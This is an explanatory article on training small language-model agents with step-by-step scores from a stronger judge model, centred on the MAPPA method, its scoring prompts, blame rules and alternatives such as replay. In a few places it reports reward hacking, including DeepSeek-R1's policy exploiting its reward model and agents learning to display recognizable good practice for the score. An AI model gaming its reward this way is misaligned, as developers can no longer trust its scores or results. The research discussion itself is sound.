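# Training Smaller Agents on Step-by-Step Scores from a Frontier Language Model

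## What the method is and the problem it addresses

Step-by-step scoring by a frontier language model is a method for training small language models to carry out long tasks. The small models act as agents that write code, run it, read the errors and pass files to one another. A stronger model, the judge, reads the record of that work and scores every action. A training algorithm then adjusts the agents to take high-scoring kinds of action more often and low-scoring kinds less often. After training, the agents run without the judge, which usually costs much more to run.

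The clearest example with several agents is MAPPA, a method introduced by Li, Ren and Yan (2026) in *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*. In one experiment, three copies of Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, worked as a team on data-science problems, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each action from 0 to 10. Li and colleagues call the scoring model a "coach" because it considers an agent's role and circumstances instead of checking a final product against fixed criteria. Other researchers use "judge" for a model that does the same job of scoring single actions.

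### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent here is a language model that acts in an environment. It reads the task and writes text, which may include a tool call, such as Python code to run. The environment executes the call and returns the output or an error message, which the agent reads before writing again. Each turn is called an action or step, and the full record of actions and results in one attempt is a trajectory. In the data-science experiment, a Data Engineer agent cleans the tables and saves them as files, a Modeler trains a predictive model on those files, and an Analyst loads the files and the model and writes out the predictions. A whole trajectory has at most ten turns.

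A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions. For a language model, the policy is the model itself (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, set a probability for every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and the agent writes by drawing from those probabilities one token at a time. The same situation can therefore lead to different actions on different attempts, and training depends on this variety.

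Reinforcement learning trains a model through trial and reward, without examples of correct actions. The model makes several attempts, each attempt gets a reward, and the algorithm raises the probability of the text the model wrote in attempts that scored above a baseline. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the baseline is the average reward, 0.25, each successful attempt has an advantage (its reward minus the baseline) of +0.75 and each failed one has an advantage of −0.25. In the simplest algorithms, every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. After many updates, the model behaves in ways that earn high rewards, including ways its designers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking.

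### What an outcome reward leaves out

The reward in that example is an outcome reward, a single number for the final result of a trajectory. It is usually based on ground truth, meaning a known correct answer or a measured result such as whether a program passes its tests. A process reward is a number for one action in the trajectory.

Outcome rewards work well in mathematics, where a model writes one long answer and a program checks the last line. They are much less informative when the model has to act over many turns. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the problem, Zhang (2026) puts typical agent trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns. In one software-engineering set-up, the average attempt took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the agent makes a fatal tool call on turn 3 and then dozens of sensible ones, an outcome reward penalizes all of them equally. By Zhang's rough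 calculation, a pass-or-fail reward gives a signal per action that is about 100 times noisier in a 100-turn task than in a single-turn task.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions caused a success or failure and, when there are several agents, which agent was responsible. *How to finetune any multiagent system on any task*, a project page by Li and colleagues, gives the example of a pipeline whose last agent crashes when it tries to open a file that an earlier agent didn't save. A shared outcome reward penalizes the last agent for trying to open the file, even though that was the right thing to do.

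The length of each run makes this worse. A single run of a multi-agent system can take minutes or hours, and the training algorithm receives only one number at the end. The project page compares this to "sucking supervision from a straw". If all eight attempts at a problem fail, the average is 0, every advantage is 0, and the agent learns nothing. This often happens with small models on hard tasks. A judge can still score an attempt that failed at the last step higher than one that failed at the first. Scoring ten actions also gives the algorithm ten signals instead of one, although they are only as useful as the judge is accurate.

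Many tasks also have no answer key. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes using language models to supply the reward when a task is too ambiguous for fixed rules. Other tasks have only a partial answer key. A program's tests can pass because the agent understood the bug or because it got lucky. Passing tests don't distinguish between these cases, so *Orchard* (2026), a framework for training agents, adds a language model that judges the agent's working process.

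Li and colleagues present their method as one that works with or without ground truth. In their experiments, the judge received ground truth only when it scored the last agent's final action. It rated all earlier actions on whether they made sense in context.

### Where the idea comes from

Rewarding language models for steps instead of results began with school mathematics. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues compared the two approaches on grade-school problems and found about the same rate of wrong final answers, though feedback on steps needed less data. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems, a stronger model and far more labels. Human labelers marked each step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, producing some 800,000 usable labels on 75,000 solutions. The researchers then trained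 a process reward model, which predicts whether a step is correct, and tested it by having it choose among many candidate solutions to the same problem. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

Lightman and colleagues explained their result in terms of credit assignment. Most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so labeling a whole attempt "wrong" gives little information, whereas a step label shows where the mistake is. They also used their large reward model in place of human labelers to train smaller reward models, an early case of a big model supervising small ones step by step. They deliberately did not train the solution-writing model with reinforcement learning, so their result is about picking good solutions and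 leaves open whether a model improves when step scores become its reward.

Later work tried to reduce the cost of the labels. One popular technique has a model finish the solution several times from a given step, and counts the step as correct if enough of the endings reach the right answer. This needs no human labelers but still requires an answer key, as do most automated methods, according to *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026). A language model can also label the steps directly. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared all three sources of labels. On a test of finding errors in solutions, human labels gave the best reward model despite being the smallest dataset, language-model labels came second, and repeated completions came last. The order reversed when the reward models had to pick the best of eight solutions, although the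 models trained on human and language-model labels differed by less than half a point on that task.

By then some of the field had chosen to reward outcomes instead of steps. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 on mathematics and code with rule-based outcome rewards. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, a 2026 study that reconstructs how research projects unfolded, reports that the lab dropped process reward models early on because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to judge, and because a learned reward invites reward hacking and needs its own retraining. The lab did keep a learned reward model for general helpfulness, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the policy learned to exploit it. The first two objections are weaker for agents, because tool calls divide a trajectory into natural steps and error messages give a judge some evidence about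 whether a step was correct. The concern about reward hacking applies equally to agents.

The method also builds on work on AI feedback. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique behind the first widely used chatbots, trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic began replacing some of those people with a language model. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared the two kinds of feedback in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Human raters preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to those of a baseline without feedback training 71% of the time, and the human-feedback model's summaries 73% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When raters compared the two models' summaries with each other, they preferred each equally often. Lee and colleagues estimated that labeling by a language model cost less than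 a tenth as much as human labeling.

They also tried a simpler approach, which is the closest precursor to the method here. They skipped the reward model and had an off-the-shelf language model rate each response from 1 to 10 during training, then used the rating as the reward. A trained reward model becomes less reliable as the policy changes, because it learned from the policy's early outputs. The direct approach avoids having to retrain it, and raters preferred its summaries 60% of the time over those from the conventional version with a labeler of the same size. However, each rating covered a whole response, and the tasks were summarization and conversation, with no tools and no long sequence of actions to divide the credit among.

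Language models had meanwhile become common as graders. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the practice to MT-Bench, a 2023 chat evaluation that prompts a model to compare two answers and name the better one. Researchers soon used the same kind of prompt to produce training data. Lambert cautions that prompted graders have tended to do worse than purpose-built reward models on tests of reward models. Developers still use language models as graders in large-scale training. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek now reports using a generative reward model, which writes out its assessment, for hard-to-verify tasks in DeepSeek-V4.

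MAPPA combines these lines of work by scoring each step, as in process supervision, with an off-the-shelf language model, as in AI feedback. It applies this method to several agents whose actions depend on each other.

### Judges, process reward models and value functions

Three different things can assign a number to an intermediate step of a trajectory, and the literature does not always distinguish them. The word "critic" is especially confusing because it means a value function in classical reinforcement learning, while some recent papers use it for a prompted language model. The table uses Lambert's definitions for the two trained models.

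| | Prompted judge | Process reward model | Value function |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the number means | How good this action was, under written instructions | Whether this step is correct | How much reward to expect from here on |
| Where the ability comes from | General training, plus a prompt | Training on labeled steps | Training on the rewards the policy earns |
| During the agent's training | Usually stays fixed | Usually stays fixed, and can go stale | Keeps learning alongside the agent |

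In the example of the Analyst with the missing file, a judge given the Analyst's role and the files the Analyst received can rate the attempt to load the file as reasonable. A good value function would return a low number both before and after the attempt, since the run is likely to fail either way. A process reward model trained on algebra has no basis for scoring the attempt.

Prompting can also turn a judge into something close to a value function, which affected the results of an experiment with a single agent. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on a table. A fixed external model called JEV read each finished trajectory and scored every action, and the researchers added those scores to the outcome reward. The trained agent completed 82.9%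 of the test tasks when they asked JEV whether each action had helped achieve the goal, but 69.3% when they asked whether the task would succeed after each action. Outcome rewards alone gave 72.8%, a figure the researchers took from an earlier paper and did not rerun. Because JEV sees the whole trajectory, the question about success has the same answer at every step and mostly repeats the outcome reward.

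JEV is not a frontier model. It returns probabilities instead of text, and its scores cost $22 to $30 per training run. When it chose the actions itself, it completed only 42.9% of the tasks. A judge evidently does not have to be better at the tasks than the agent it trains, at least when it can review a finished attempt of at most 30 actions.

Some systems share features of both process reward models and prompted judges. *SeekJudge* (2026), built for agents that operate a computer, uses DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash to produce example judgments, then trains a nine-billion-parameter model to imitate them. The smaller model sorts each step into one of nine classes. Like a process reward model, it learns from labeled steps, but the labels come from prompted larger models, so it can learn their errors as well as their skill.

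## How the judge scores a single action

### One call to the judge

MAPPA's judge scores every action in a separate call and keeps no memory of earlier calls. Each call uses a prompt template with blanks, which the training program fills in for the action in question. The mathematics experiment has three agents: a Problem Solver drafts a solution, a Code Executor checks it by running Python, and a Verifier gives the final answer. For this team, Li and colleagues used a template with six blanks:

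- the problem
- the agent's role
- the input the agent received, including any text from the agent before it
- the agent's output
- the result of any tool call, including error messages
- the correct answer, which the program supplies only for the Verifier's last action

The fixed part of the prompt describes the three agents and states that the system cuts off any output after 4,000 tokens. The judge must then rate how much the output helps the team succeed, given the agent's role and the information it had. For the Code Executor, the judge also considers whether the code is valid and solves the problem. For the Verifier, it considers whether the agent combined the earlier work correctly. The judge returns a score from 0 ("terrible") to 10 ("perfect"), which the program rescales to between 0 and 1. If the judge has the correct answer, it separately reports whether the Verifier got it right.

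The template has no blank for what happened later, so the judge can't consider whether the next agent found a draft useful. JEV, the judge in the household-task experiment, instead read each whole attempt before scoring anything. One attempt at a mathematics problem needs about three to nine judge calls of two to five seconds each, and waiting for them was the main bottleneck in training.

Li and colleagues chose whole numbers up to ten because, according to a footnote, this worked better than asking the judge for a decimal between 0 and 1. They suggest that language models' training data contains many ratings out of ten, which gives a score of 7 a clearer meaning than 0.305. They give no figures for the comparison, so readers can't tell how large the difference was or which tasks it came from.

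A separate experiment suggests that 0–10 may not be the best choice either. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six language models rate the same 150 items on three scales. The average human and average model ratings agreed most on the 0–5 scale (0.853, where 1 is perfect agreement) and least on the 0–10 scale (0.805). For Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, which is MAPPA's judge for mathematics, the figures were 0.782 and 0.749. These gaps are small, and the scales ranked differently for one of the six sources of items, a set of chat questions. The experiment didn't include a 0–1 scale, so it neither supports nor contradicts the footnote. Its items, such as summaries and pairs of sentences, are also simpler to rate than an agent's code.

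### Score bands and caps

The mathematics prompt defines only 0 and 10, so the judge has to decide for itself what a 6 means. The data-science prompt describes the whole range. (It is unclear which model applied it. The paper's text names Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a table of settings lists a preview of Gemini 3 Pro.)

| Score | What it means in the data-science prompt |
|---|---|
| 10 | The agent exceeded expectations |
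| 8–9 | The code ran, the agent saved all required files, and the method is sound |
| 6–7 | The code ran and the agent saved most files, with minor issues |
| 4–5 | The agent tried, but its code had errors |
| 2–3 | The code crashed because of an earlier agent's failure |
| 0–1 | The agent produced nothing useful |

Most of these bands depend on whether the code ran and the files exist. A judge can check both from the tool output, which should make its scores more consistent. But the quality of the analysis matters mainly at the top of the scale. The 2–3 band also gives a low score to an agent that did nothing wrong, which conflicts with the method's rules for blaming earlier agents.

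For the Analyst's final action, the judge also receives measured results, and the prompt caps the score according to how good they are. In classification tasks, where the model predicts a category, the cap depends on ROC-AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. In regression tasks, where the model predicts a number, the cap depends on the root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of a mistake. This error is expressed as a percentage of the range of true values.

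| ROC-AUC (classification) | Error as a share of the range (regression) | Highest score allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | Under 10% | 9 |
| 0.75–0.85 | 10–25% | 8 |
| 0.65–0.75 | 25–50% | 6 |
| 0.55–0.65 | Over 50% | 4 |
| Under 0.55 | – | 3 |

The caps are much stricter for classification than for regression. A classifier that guesses at random can earn at most a 3. A regression model that always predicts the average has an error equal to the standard deviation of the true values. That is about 29% of the range if the values are spread evenly, and often below 25% if they cluster in the middle, so this useless model could earn a 6 or even an 8. Li and colleagues found that their judge scored regression tasks higher than classification tasks for all three agents, which they describe as a bias of the judge. The caps may explain part of the gap for the Analyst, but they can't explain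 it for the other two agents, whose scores had no caps.

Below the cap, the judge sets the score at its own discretion. *How to finetune any multiagent system on any task* gives the example of a classifier with 89% accuracy but an F1 score of 0.23. F1 is low when a model misses many cases of the target class or raises many false alarms. The judge inferred that one class was much more common than the other and that the classifier had not learned to tell them apart. It gave the action 4 out of 10, whereas averaging the two measures would have made the result look decent.

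### What the sample scores would reinforce

Li and colleagues print four of the judge's responses from training but leave out the agents' work, so readers can't check whether the judge understood it. The scores are decimals, such as 0.8, even though both prompts ask for a number from 0 to 10. Li and colleagues don't explain why, but they may have rescaled the scores for printing, or the samples may come from runs with an earlier prompt.

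The judge gave the 0.8 to a Problem Solver that was counting rectangles in a regular twelve-sided polygon. According to the judge, the agent saw early on that a rectangle's diagonals must be diameters of the surrounding circle. It wrongly assumed that the diagonals must also be perpendicular, tested this against an example in the problem, and dropped the assumption. But it also dropped the idea of using diameters, switched to a harder method and got stuck. The judge praised the self-correction and called the reasoning high-quality.

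A high score here would reinforce the habit of testing an assumption against an example, which is useful in almost any problem. But because the score covers the whole action, it would also reinforce abandoning a promising idea and stopping without an answer. Under the prompt, the score should reflect how much the output helps the team, so 0.8 looks generous for a draft with no solution, which leaves the Code Executor little to check. In another sample, a Problem Solver chose a good strategy for a grid-coloring problem and carried it through, but wrongly treated the two columns of the grid as independent. The judge described this as "a very strong attempt" and gave it 0.6. The score may be lower because a finished but wrong draft is more likely to mislead the next agent than an unfinished one, though the judge's response doesn't mention this.

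In the first data-science sample, the judge gave a 0.6 to a Data Engineer agent preparing medical records for a model that predicts strokes. The agent created two new features, an age group and a ratio of body-mass index to age, but it had listed the columns to process before creating them, so the next step of its code silently discarded both. The judge spotted the mistake by reading the code and called it a "critical flaw". It also praised the agent for using standard tools that keep information from the test data out of training, and for fixing the random seed to make the results repeatable.

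Whether a score of 0.6 encourages or discourages an action depends on the baseline. Before training, the Data Engineer's actions averaged 0.54 on held-out tasks. By its own score alone, this action would be slightly better than average, so the agent would become a little more likely to write such code, including the bug. The actual update also depends on the scores of later actions. The agent could learn to avoid the bug only if similar code without it scored higher on other attempts. Rewarding recognizable good practice may also teach an agent to include more of it, whether or not it improves the data.

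The lowest score, 0.1, went to an Analyst that tried to rebuild the whole pipeline when it should have loaded a trained model and applied it to new data. It fitted a new encoder, which turns categories into numbers, on the test data alone. A category that was 2 during training might then become 0, and the model would treat it as a different category. The agent also used a text-processing tool without fitting it, and tried to retrain the model on variables that did not exist in its script. The score would discourage all three mistakes, and one number is a reasonable summary because they all came from rebuilding the pipeline. Any attempt that loaded the saved objects would probably score much higher.

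The judge's explanations are far more informative than its scores, but the agents never learn from them because training uses only the scores. Li and colleagues suggest that a judge could also write out the action the agent should have taken, as a worked example for the agent to learn from. The explanations may not be the reasons for the scores. In every printed sample, the score comes before the explanation. A language model writes in order, so the explanation cannot have shaped the score, although the judge may have reasoned privately before it answered.

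### What a judge knows that the agent does not

Li and colleagues argue that a judge has more information than the agents it scores, because its input includes the results of tool calls. They also argue that it has an easier task, because criticizing an action afterwards is easier than choosing one under uncertainty.

The paper explains that an agent receives the output and errors from its own tool calls, so its description elsewhere of tool results as feedback that agents cannot see is not quite right. The judge's advantage is that it scores code after the code has run, while the agent writes it without knowing whether it will run. This helps when something crashes, but it helps less with a bug like the Data Engineer's, which produces no error message.

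The printed samples are weak evidence for the advantage because none of them quotes a tool result. In its response to the Analyst, the judge wrote that the script "would" crash, as if predicting the crash from the code. The samples suggest that the judge reads code well, which is a different skill from using tool results.

Other researchers have tested judges that can gather their own evidence. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, studied agents that analyze data and found two common errors in existing process reward models. First, the models missed silent mistakes. One agent reported that it had drawn a 5.5-kilometer risk zone around planned roads on a map and saved the image. The zone was missing from the image, but the reward model marked the step as correct. Second, the models gave low scores to useful exploration, such as guessing a column name and learning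 about the file from the resulting error, even in attempts that later reached the right answer.

To fix both problems, Qiu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter judge, DataPRM, that can run code to inspect the data before scoring a step. It gives 1 for a correct step, 0 for a mistake the agent can't recover from, and 0.5 for one it can correct after seeing the feedback. When a larger model answered each question 16 times and DataPRM picked one of the answers, the pick was right 40.9% of the time, compared with 38.0% for a majority vote and 36.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model prompted as a judge.

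Access to the data explains part of this lead. With 16 answers to choose from, a version of DataPRM that could only reason in text reached 38.9%, and one that could also run code on the data reached 39.8%. With four answers, the gain was larger, from 33.8% to 36.7%. Adding the middle score of 0.5 raised the 16-answer result to the full version's 40.9%. Each check takes about 25 seconds, but Qiu and colleagues cut the average to 3.3 seconds by running many checks in parallel.

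Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, found a bigger benefit from tools. They collected 516 attempts by agents at searching the web, managing files and databases, and editing office documents. Judges had to decide whether a whole attempt, or a single item in a search result, was correct. Some judges only read the record, while others could also open the files, query the database or visit the web pages. With tools, GPT-5-mini's F1 score (out of 100) rose from 59 to 72, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 64 to 77. The best judge without tools, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75. A cheaper model with tools can therefore come close to a stronger model without them, or beat it.

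The results on the file-management tasks are less encouraging. The published error rates imply that 58 of the 129 attempts had succeeded, so a judge that approved everything would have scored 62. Both models scored about 60 without tools. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 73 with tools, mainly because it wrongly failed only 9% of the successful attempts, down from 30%. It still approved 49% of the failed attempts, almost the same share as before, so training on its verdicts would often reward failure.

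Judges with more access also make new kinds of mistakes. They sometimes failed to use a tool, but more often they misread its output or drew the wrong conclusion from good evidence. In one task, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge compared the files, confirmed this, and considered the correct reading of the instructions, but still approved the work because the agent's interpretation was "defensible and consistent". Letting the judge take more turns improved its accuracy, but making it reason for longer did not reliably help. In an early trial on MAPPA's data-science pipeline, *Agent-as-a-Coach* combines tools with a memory of past scores.

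### Whether criticizing is easier than acting

Some evidence from mathematics supports the claim that judging an action is easier than choosing one. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test based on difficult open-ended problems, three models wrote solutions and then checked their own steps, each of which human experts had also labeled. All three models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly.

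That is a low bar, however, because a model that approved every step would be right exactly as often as its steps were correct, making the two percentages equal. The result shows that the models caught some of their own errors without rejecting too many good steps, but not that they caught most of their errors.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that how closely a model's solving ability was related to its checking ability depended on the difficulty of the problem. On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving were also better at checking. On very hard problems, better solvers were little better at checking. On easy problems, strong models with similar solving ability differed widely in how well they checked, and a model could solve a problem correctly yet miss a subtle error in another model's solution.

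For some tasks, acting may be easier than judging. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares this to a large dartboard, which is easy to hit but hard to outline exactly. If a question has many acceptable answers, a model needs to find only one, whereas a judge must be able to tell any acceptable answer from any near miss. In data science, many ways of preparing a table often work well enough, and it may be easier to write one than to find the subtle flaw in someone else's.

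These findings matter for how strong a judge has to be. Li and colleagues expect weaker judges to work too, with scores that are noisier but still point in the right direction. They didn't test this, since they used a cheaper model for mathematics and a stronger one for data science and never compared two judges on the same task. *how to train any multiagent systems end to end from ai*, a post about MAPPA on the forum LessWrong, leaves open how weak the judge can be before the method stops working.

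Their expectation depends on the kind of mistakes a weaker judge makes. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of actions, so they slow training down without changing its direction. Consistent mistakes add up instead, so if a judge always favors confident writing, for example, more training will produce more confident writing. The best evidence for weak judges is still JEV, which helped train an agent that was much better than JEV itself at the household tasks. But that agent also received a reward for real success, which could have corrected some of JEV's mistakes.

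### A new rubric for every step

MAPPA uses the same prompt for every action of a given team throughout training. In *ARCO*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead use a small model that writes new criteria for each action and keeps learning as the agent improves. They point out that an agent's mistakes change over time. A fixed rubric might check whether the agent searched for information, but once the agent has learned to do that, its mistake is more likely to be searching for the wrong thing.

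The agents answer questions that take several searches, such as one about the founding date of the university where Sergei Tokarev was a professor. At each step, the agent either searches or gives its final answer. The rubric model reads the question, the steps so far and the new action, then writes three short criteria. These might include whether an early search targets the right person or place, or whether the evidence supports a final answer. The model scores the action on each criterion from −1 to 1, and the average is the reward for that step.

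GPT-5.4, a frontier model, is used only at the start. It writes example criteria and scores for a set of completed attempts, and the rubric model learns to imitate them. The rubric model then learns from the outcome of each attempt, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Training pushes the step scores to add up to that number. Suppose an attempt succeeds after three actions with scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. The total is 0.7, which is 0.3 too low, so the penalty is 0.3 squared, or 0.09. Training then adjusts the model to give such actions higher scores. A second penalty keeps the criteria close to their original style, because the model could otherwise start writing meaningless text that happened to produce scores with the right total.

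MAPPA's judge can give 0.8 to good reasoning in a failed attempt without lowering the scores of other actions. In ARCO, the scores in a failed attempt should add up to zero, so a positive score for a good search has to be balanced by a negative score elsewhere. This rule ties the scores to whether the attempt succeeded, but it requires a known answer for every training question, so ARCO can't replace a judge on tasks without an answer key.

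Tian and colleagues tested ARCO on three sets of questions with two small models as agents. It gave more exactly correct answers than every rival method in all six combinations, but its lead over the best rival was only 0.8 to 2.8 percentage points, which is small for tests of 500 questions each. Writing new criteria for each step seems to help. On one set of questions, a four-billion-parameter agent answered 42.8% correctly with ARCO and 38.0% when the rubric model used the same three criteria for every step. On another set, the gap was only 1.4 points. Asking for more criteria did not improve the results, because the rubric model mostly repeated the same criteria in different words.

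The size of the rubric model hardly mattered. A model with 0.6 billion parameters trained the agent as well as one with four billion, and one with eight billion did slightly worse. This gives some support to the idea that a judge can be small if it starts from a frontier model's examples and then learns from correct answers. MAPPA's judge has neither the examples nor the correct answers to learn from.

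ARCO's scores are least informative for the steps in the middle of an attempt. Tian and colleagues measured how well the score of a single action separated attempts that ended correctly from those that did not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores for final answers reached 0.82 to 0.87, but those for searches only 0.58 to 0.65. Some gap is expected, since a wrong answer can follow a good search. Tian and colleagues attribute the gap to their training rule, which fixes the total of the scores but not how to divide it among the steps. The rubric model can satisfy the rule largely by recognizing good final answers, and it learns much less about the searches that led to them.

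## How the judge decides which agent is responsible

Suppose the Data Engineer on the data-science team cleans the tables and saves the training data but does not save `X_test.pkl`, the cleaned test data. The Modeler needs only the training data, so it still trains a model and saves it as `model.pkl`. The Analyst then tries to load `X_test.pkl`, Python stops with a `FileNotFoundError`, and the team produces no predictions.

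With a shared outcome reward, every action in this attempt gets 0. If the team succeeds half the time, the baseline is 0.5 and every action has an advantage of −0.5. Training then makes the Modeler slightly less likely to repeat good work. Over enough attempts this evens out, because the same work gets +0.5 when the Data Engineer remembers the file and the team succeeds. A shared reward is therefore noisy, and averaging out the noise takes many attempts.

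A judge scores each agent separately. *How to finetune any multiagent system on any task* works through this failure and gives the scores in the third column below. The last column shows what MAPPA's printed prompt for data-science tasks implies.

| Agent | Shared outcome reward | Score on the project page | Score band in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Engineer | 0 | 3 out of 10 | 6–7 if the missing file counts as a minor issue, otherwise lower |
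| Modeler | 0 | 8 out of 10 | 8–9 |
| Analyst | 0 | 6 out of 10 | 2–3 |

### MAPPA's rules for assigning blame

The judge's prompt lists the files that each agent must save. If the team has produced no predictions, the judge has instructions to find the cause from the list of saved files and the error message.

| Evidence | Agent at fault |
|---|---|
| `X_test.pkl` is missing | Data Engineer |
| `model.pkl` is missing | Modeler |
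| The Analyst's code stops with a KeyError or TypeError | Probably the Analyst |
| Both files exist, but the Analyst's code has a bug | Analyst |

These rules are reliable for missing files, since a file either exists or doesn't. They are less reliable when a file exists but has the wrong contents. If the Data Engineer drops a column from the test data, the Analyst's code may stop with a KeyError, Python's error for a missing column. The rule would then attribute the error to the Analyst, even though the Data Engineer caused it.

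Li and colleagues write that the judge gives the low score to the agent that should have saved the file, not to the agent that ran into the problem. But the scoring bands contradict this by giving a 2 or 3 to an agent whose crash was caused by an earlier agent. Before training, the three agents' average scores were between 4.6 and 5.6, and training compares all their scores with one another, so a 2 or 3 on its own would discourage the Analyst's action, while the project page's 6 would mildly encourage it. Read literally, the bands could even shift the blame from the Data Engineer to the Analyst, because the Data Engineer's code ran and saved most of the required files.

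Some penalty for the Analyst may be fair. Its instructions list the available files and require it to check that list before loading anything and report any missing files, so an Analyst that crashes on a missing file has ignored them. But the scoring bands don't clearly cover an Analyst that follows the instructions and reports the problem. It wouldn't save the required predictions, so a judge could give it 0–1 for producing nothing useful, which is lower than the score for crashing.

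### What the judge can see of later events

The judge scores each action in a separate call, so if it blames the Data Engineer while scoring the Analyst, the Data Engineer's score doesn't change. According to the project page, the judge scores each action as it happens, so it has already set the Data Engineer's score before the Analyst runs.

The judge can still catch the missing file in that earlier call, because the prompt lists the files the Data Engineer must save and the tool output shows which ones it saved. People who knew what the pipeline needs wrote this checklist in advance, so the judge doesn't rely on the crash to find the fault. If the checklist doesn't cover a fault, such as a way of filling in missing values that will later hurt the model, the judge has to predict the damage.

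Li and colleagues describe the judge inconsistently. They write in one place that it has full context about each agent's consequences, and in another that it critiques each agent without knowing which improvements matter. The printed prompts support the second description, since they include nothing from later agents. The training algorithm adds later scores to earlier ones, but the sum doesn't identify which agent caused the result.

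Scoring one turn at a time creates a similar problem within a single agent's work. The Data Engineer has up to three turns and may sensibly spend the first looking at the data. A judge scoring that turn sees no saved files and has to guess whether the agent will save any later.

### Plausible explanations and tested causes

According to the project page, an advantage of the judge is that it doesn't need counterfactual reasoning, which asks what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. The judge only checks what each agent produced. This gives a plausible explanation of the failure, but testing it would require changing the suspected action, rerunning the rest of the pipeline and seeing whether the result improved.

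For the missing file, the two will usually agree, but not always. The Analyst's script might contain another bug further down, which it crashed before reaching. The missing file would still explain the crash, but saving the file wouldn't have made the attempt succeed.

They can also diverge when a mistake is easy to see but does little harm. The Data Engineer's bug in the stroke-prediction sample may be such a case. The model still had the age and body-mass index from which the agent built the two lost features, so it might have predicted strokes almost as well without them. Only a rerun with the bug fixed would show how much it mattered. Conversely, a Modeler can choose a reasonable algorithm that happens to do badly on the data. A judge can correctly find the first error in an attempt and still be wrong about whether that error changed the outcome.

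### Replaying the run many times

One way to test a cause is to adapt the repeated completions that researchers use to label steps in mathematics. The agents finish the task several times from the action in question, and the average result is

Q = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

Here Q is the estimated worth of the action, N is the number of continuations, and each R is the outcome reward of one continuation. *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024) applied this to single agents, with five continuations per step. When these averages were used as rewards in a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the agent averaged 64.8 out of 100 across the paper's tests, compared with 42.0 with outcome rewards. Most of the gap came from household tasks, which are scored only as success or failure. On an online shopping task that gives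 partial credit, the two kinds of reward did equally well.

In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to teams. Their method, C3, samples several alternative messages from one agent at the same point in a run, then continues the run to the end from each one. A message's advantage is its result minus the average result of the other alternatives.

Suppose the example has four versions of the Data Engineer's work, each continued four times. The version that forgets the file never succeeds, while the other three succeed in 75%, 50% and 75% of their continuations. Those three average 67%, so forgetting the file has an advantage of −0.67. The Analyst starts with the file already missing. If every version of its work fails, every advantage is 0, and training neither rewards nor penalizes the Analyst for a situation it couldn't change. If one version did rebuild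 the missing file from the original test data, replay would show that too.

But the Modeler's advantage is also 0, because the attempt will fail whatever the Modeler does. With replay, the Modeler can't learn from good work in a run like this, but it can with the judge's score of 8.

Replay can take a lot of computation. The data-science team has up to ten turns, so trying four alternatives at every turn, with four continuations each, would take 160 partial runs for a ten-turn attempt, and many of those runs would have to train a new predictive model. A judge needs ten calls for the same attempt, and Li and colleagues estimate that all the judge calls in a mathematics training run cost $50 to $150.

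Replaying takes much less computation for teams with short runs, because the continuations reuse everything that came before. Chen and colleagues trained a two-agent mathematics team by sampling two plans from the first agent and four solutions to each plan from the second. This takes ten messages, while eight separate runs would take sixteen. On a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check, the trained team solved 82.8%, compared with 74.5% when both agents received a shared outcome reward and 69.3% when a trained value function supplied the advantages.

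Chen and colleagues also measured how well four continuations per alternative ranked the first agent's messages. On the two-agent team, the ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with a ranking based on sixteen fresh continuations, compared with 0.29 for a critic trained on the same runs. That critic was not a prompted frontier model, so its result is weak evidence about MAPPA's judge. Nobody appears to have compared MAPPA's judge with replay.

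Teams with more agents need more continuations. Chen and colleagues split the continuations in half and checked whether both halves ranked the first agent's messages in the same order. The correlation between the halves was 0.64 for two agents, 0.16 for three and 0.01 for ten. It fell mainly because the messages differed less in their effects on the final result. By their formula, a three-agent team would need about nine times as many continuations to match the two-agent correlation. Their three-agent team, which plans, solves and verifies, closely resembles MAPPA's mathematics team.

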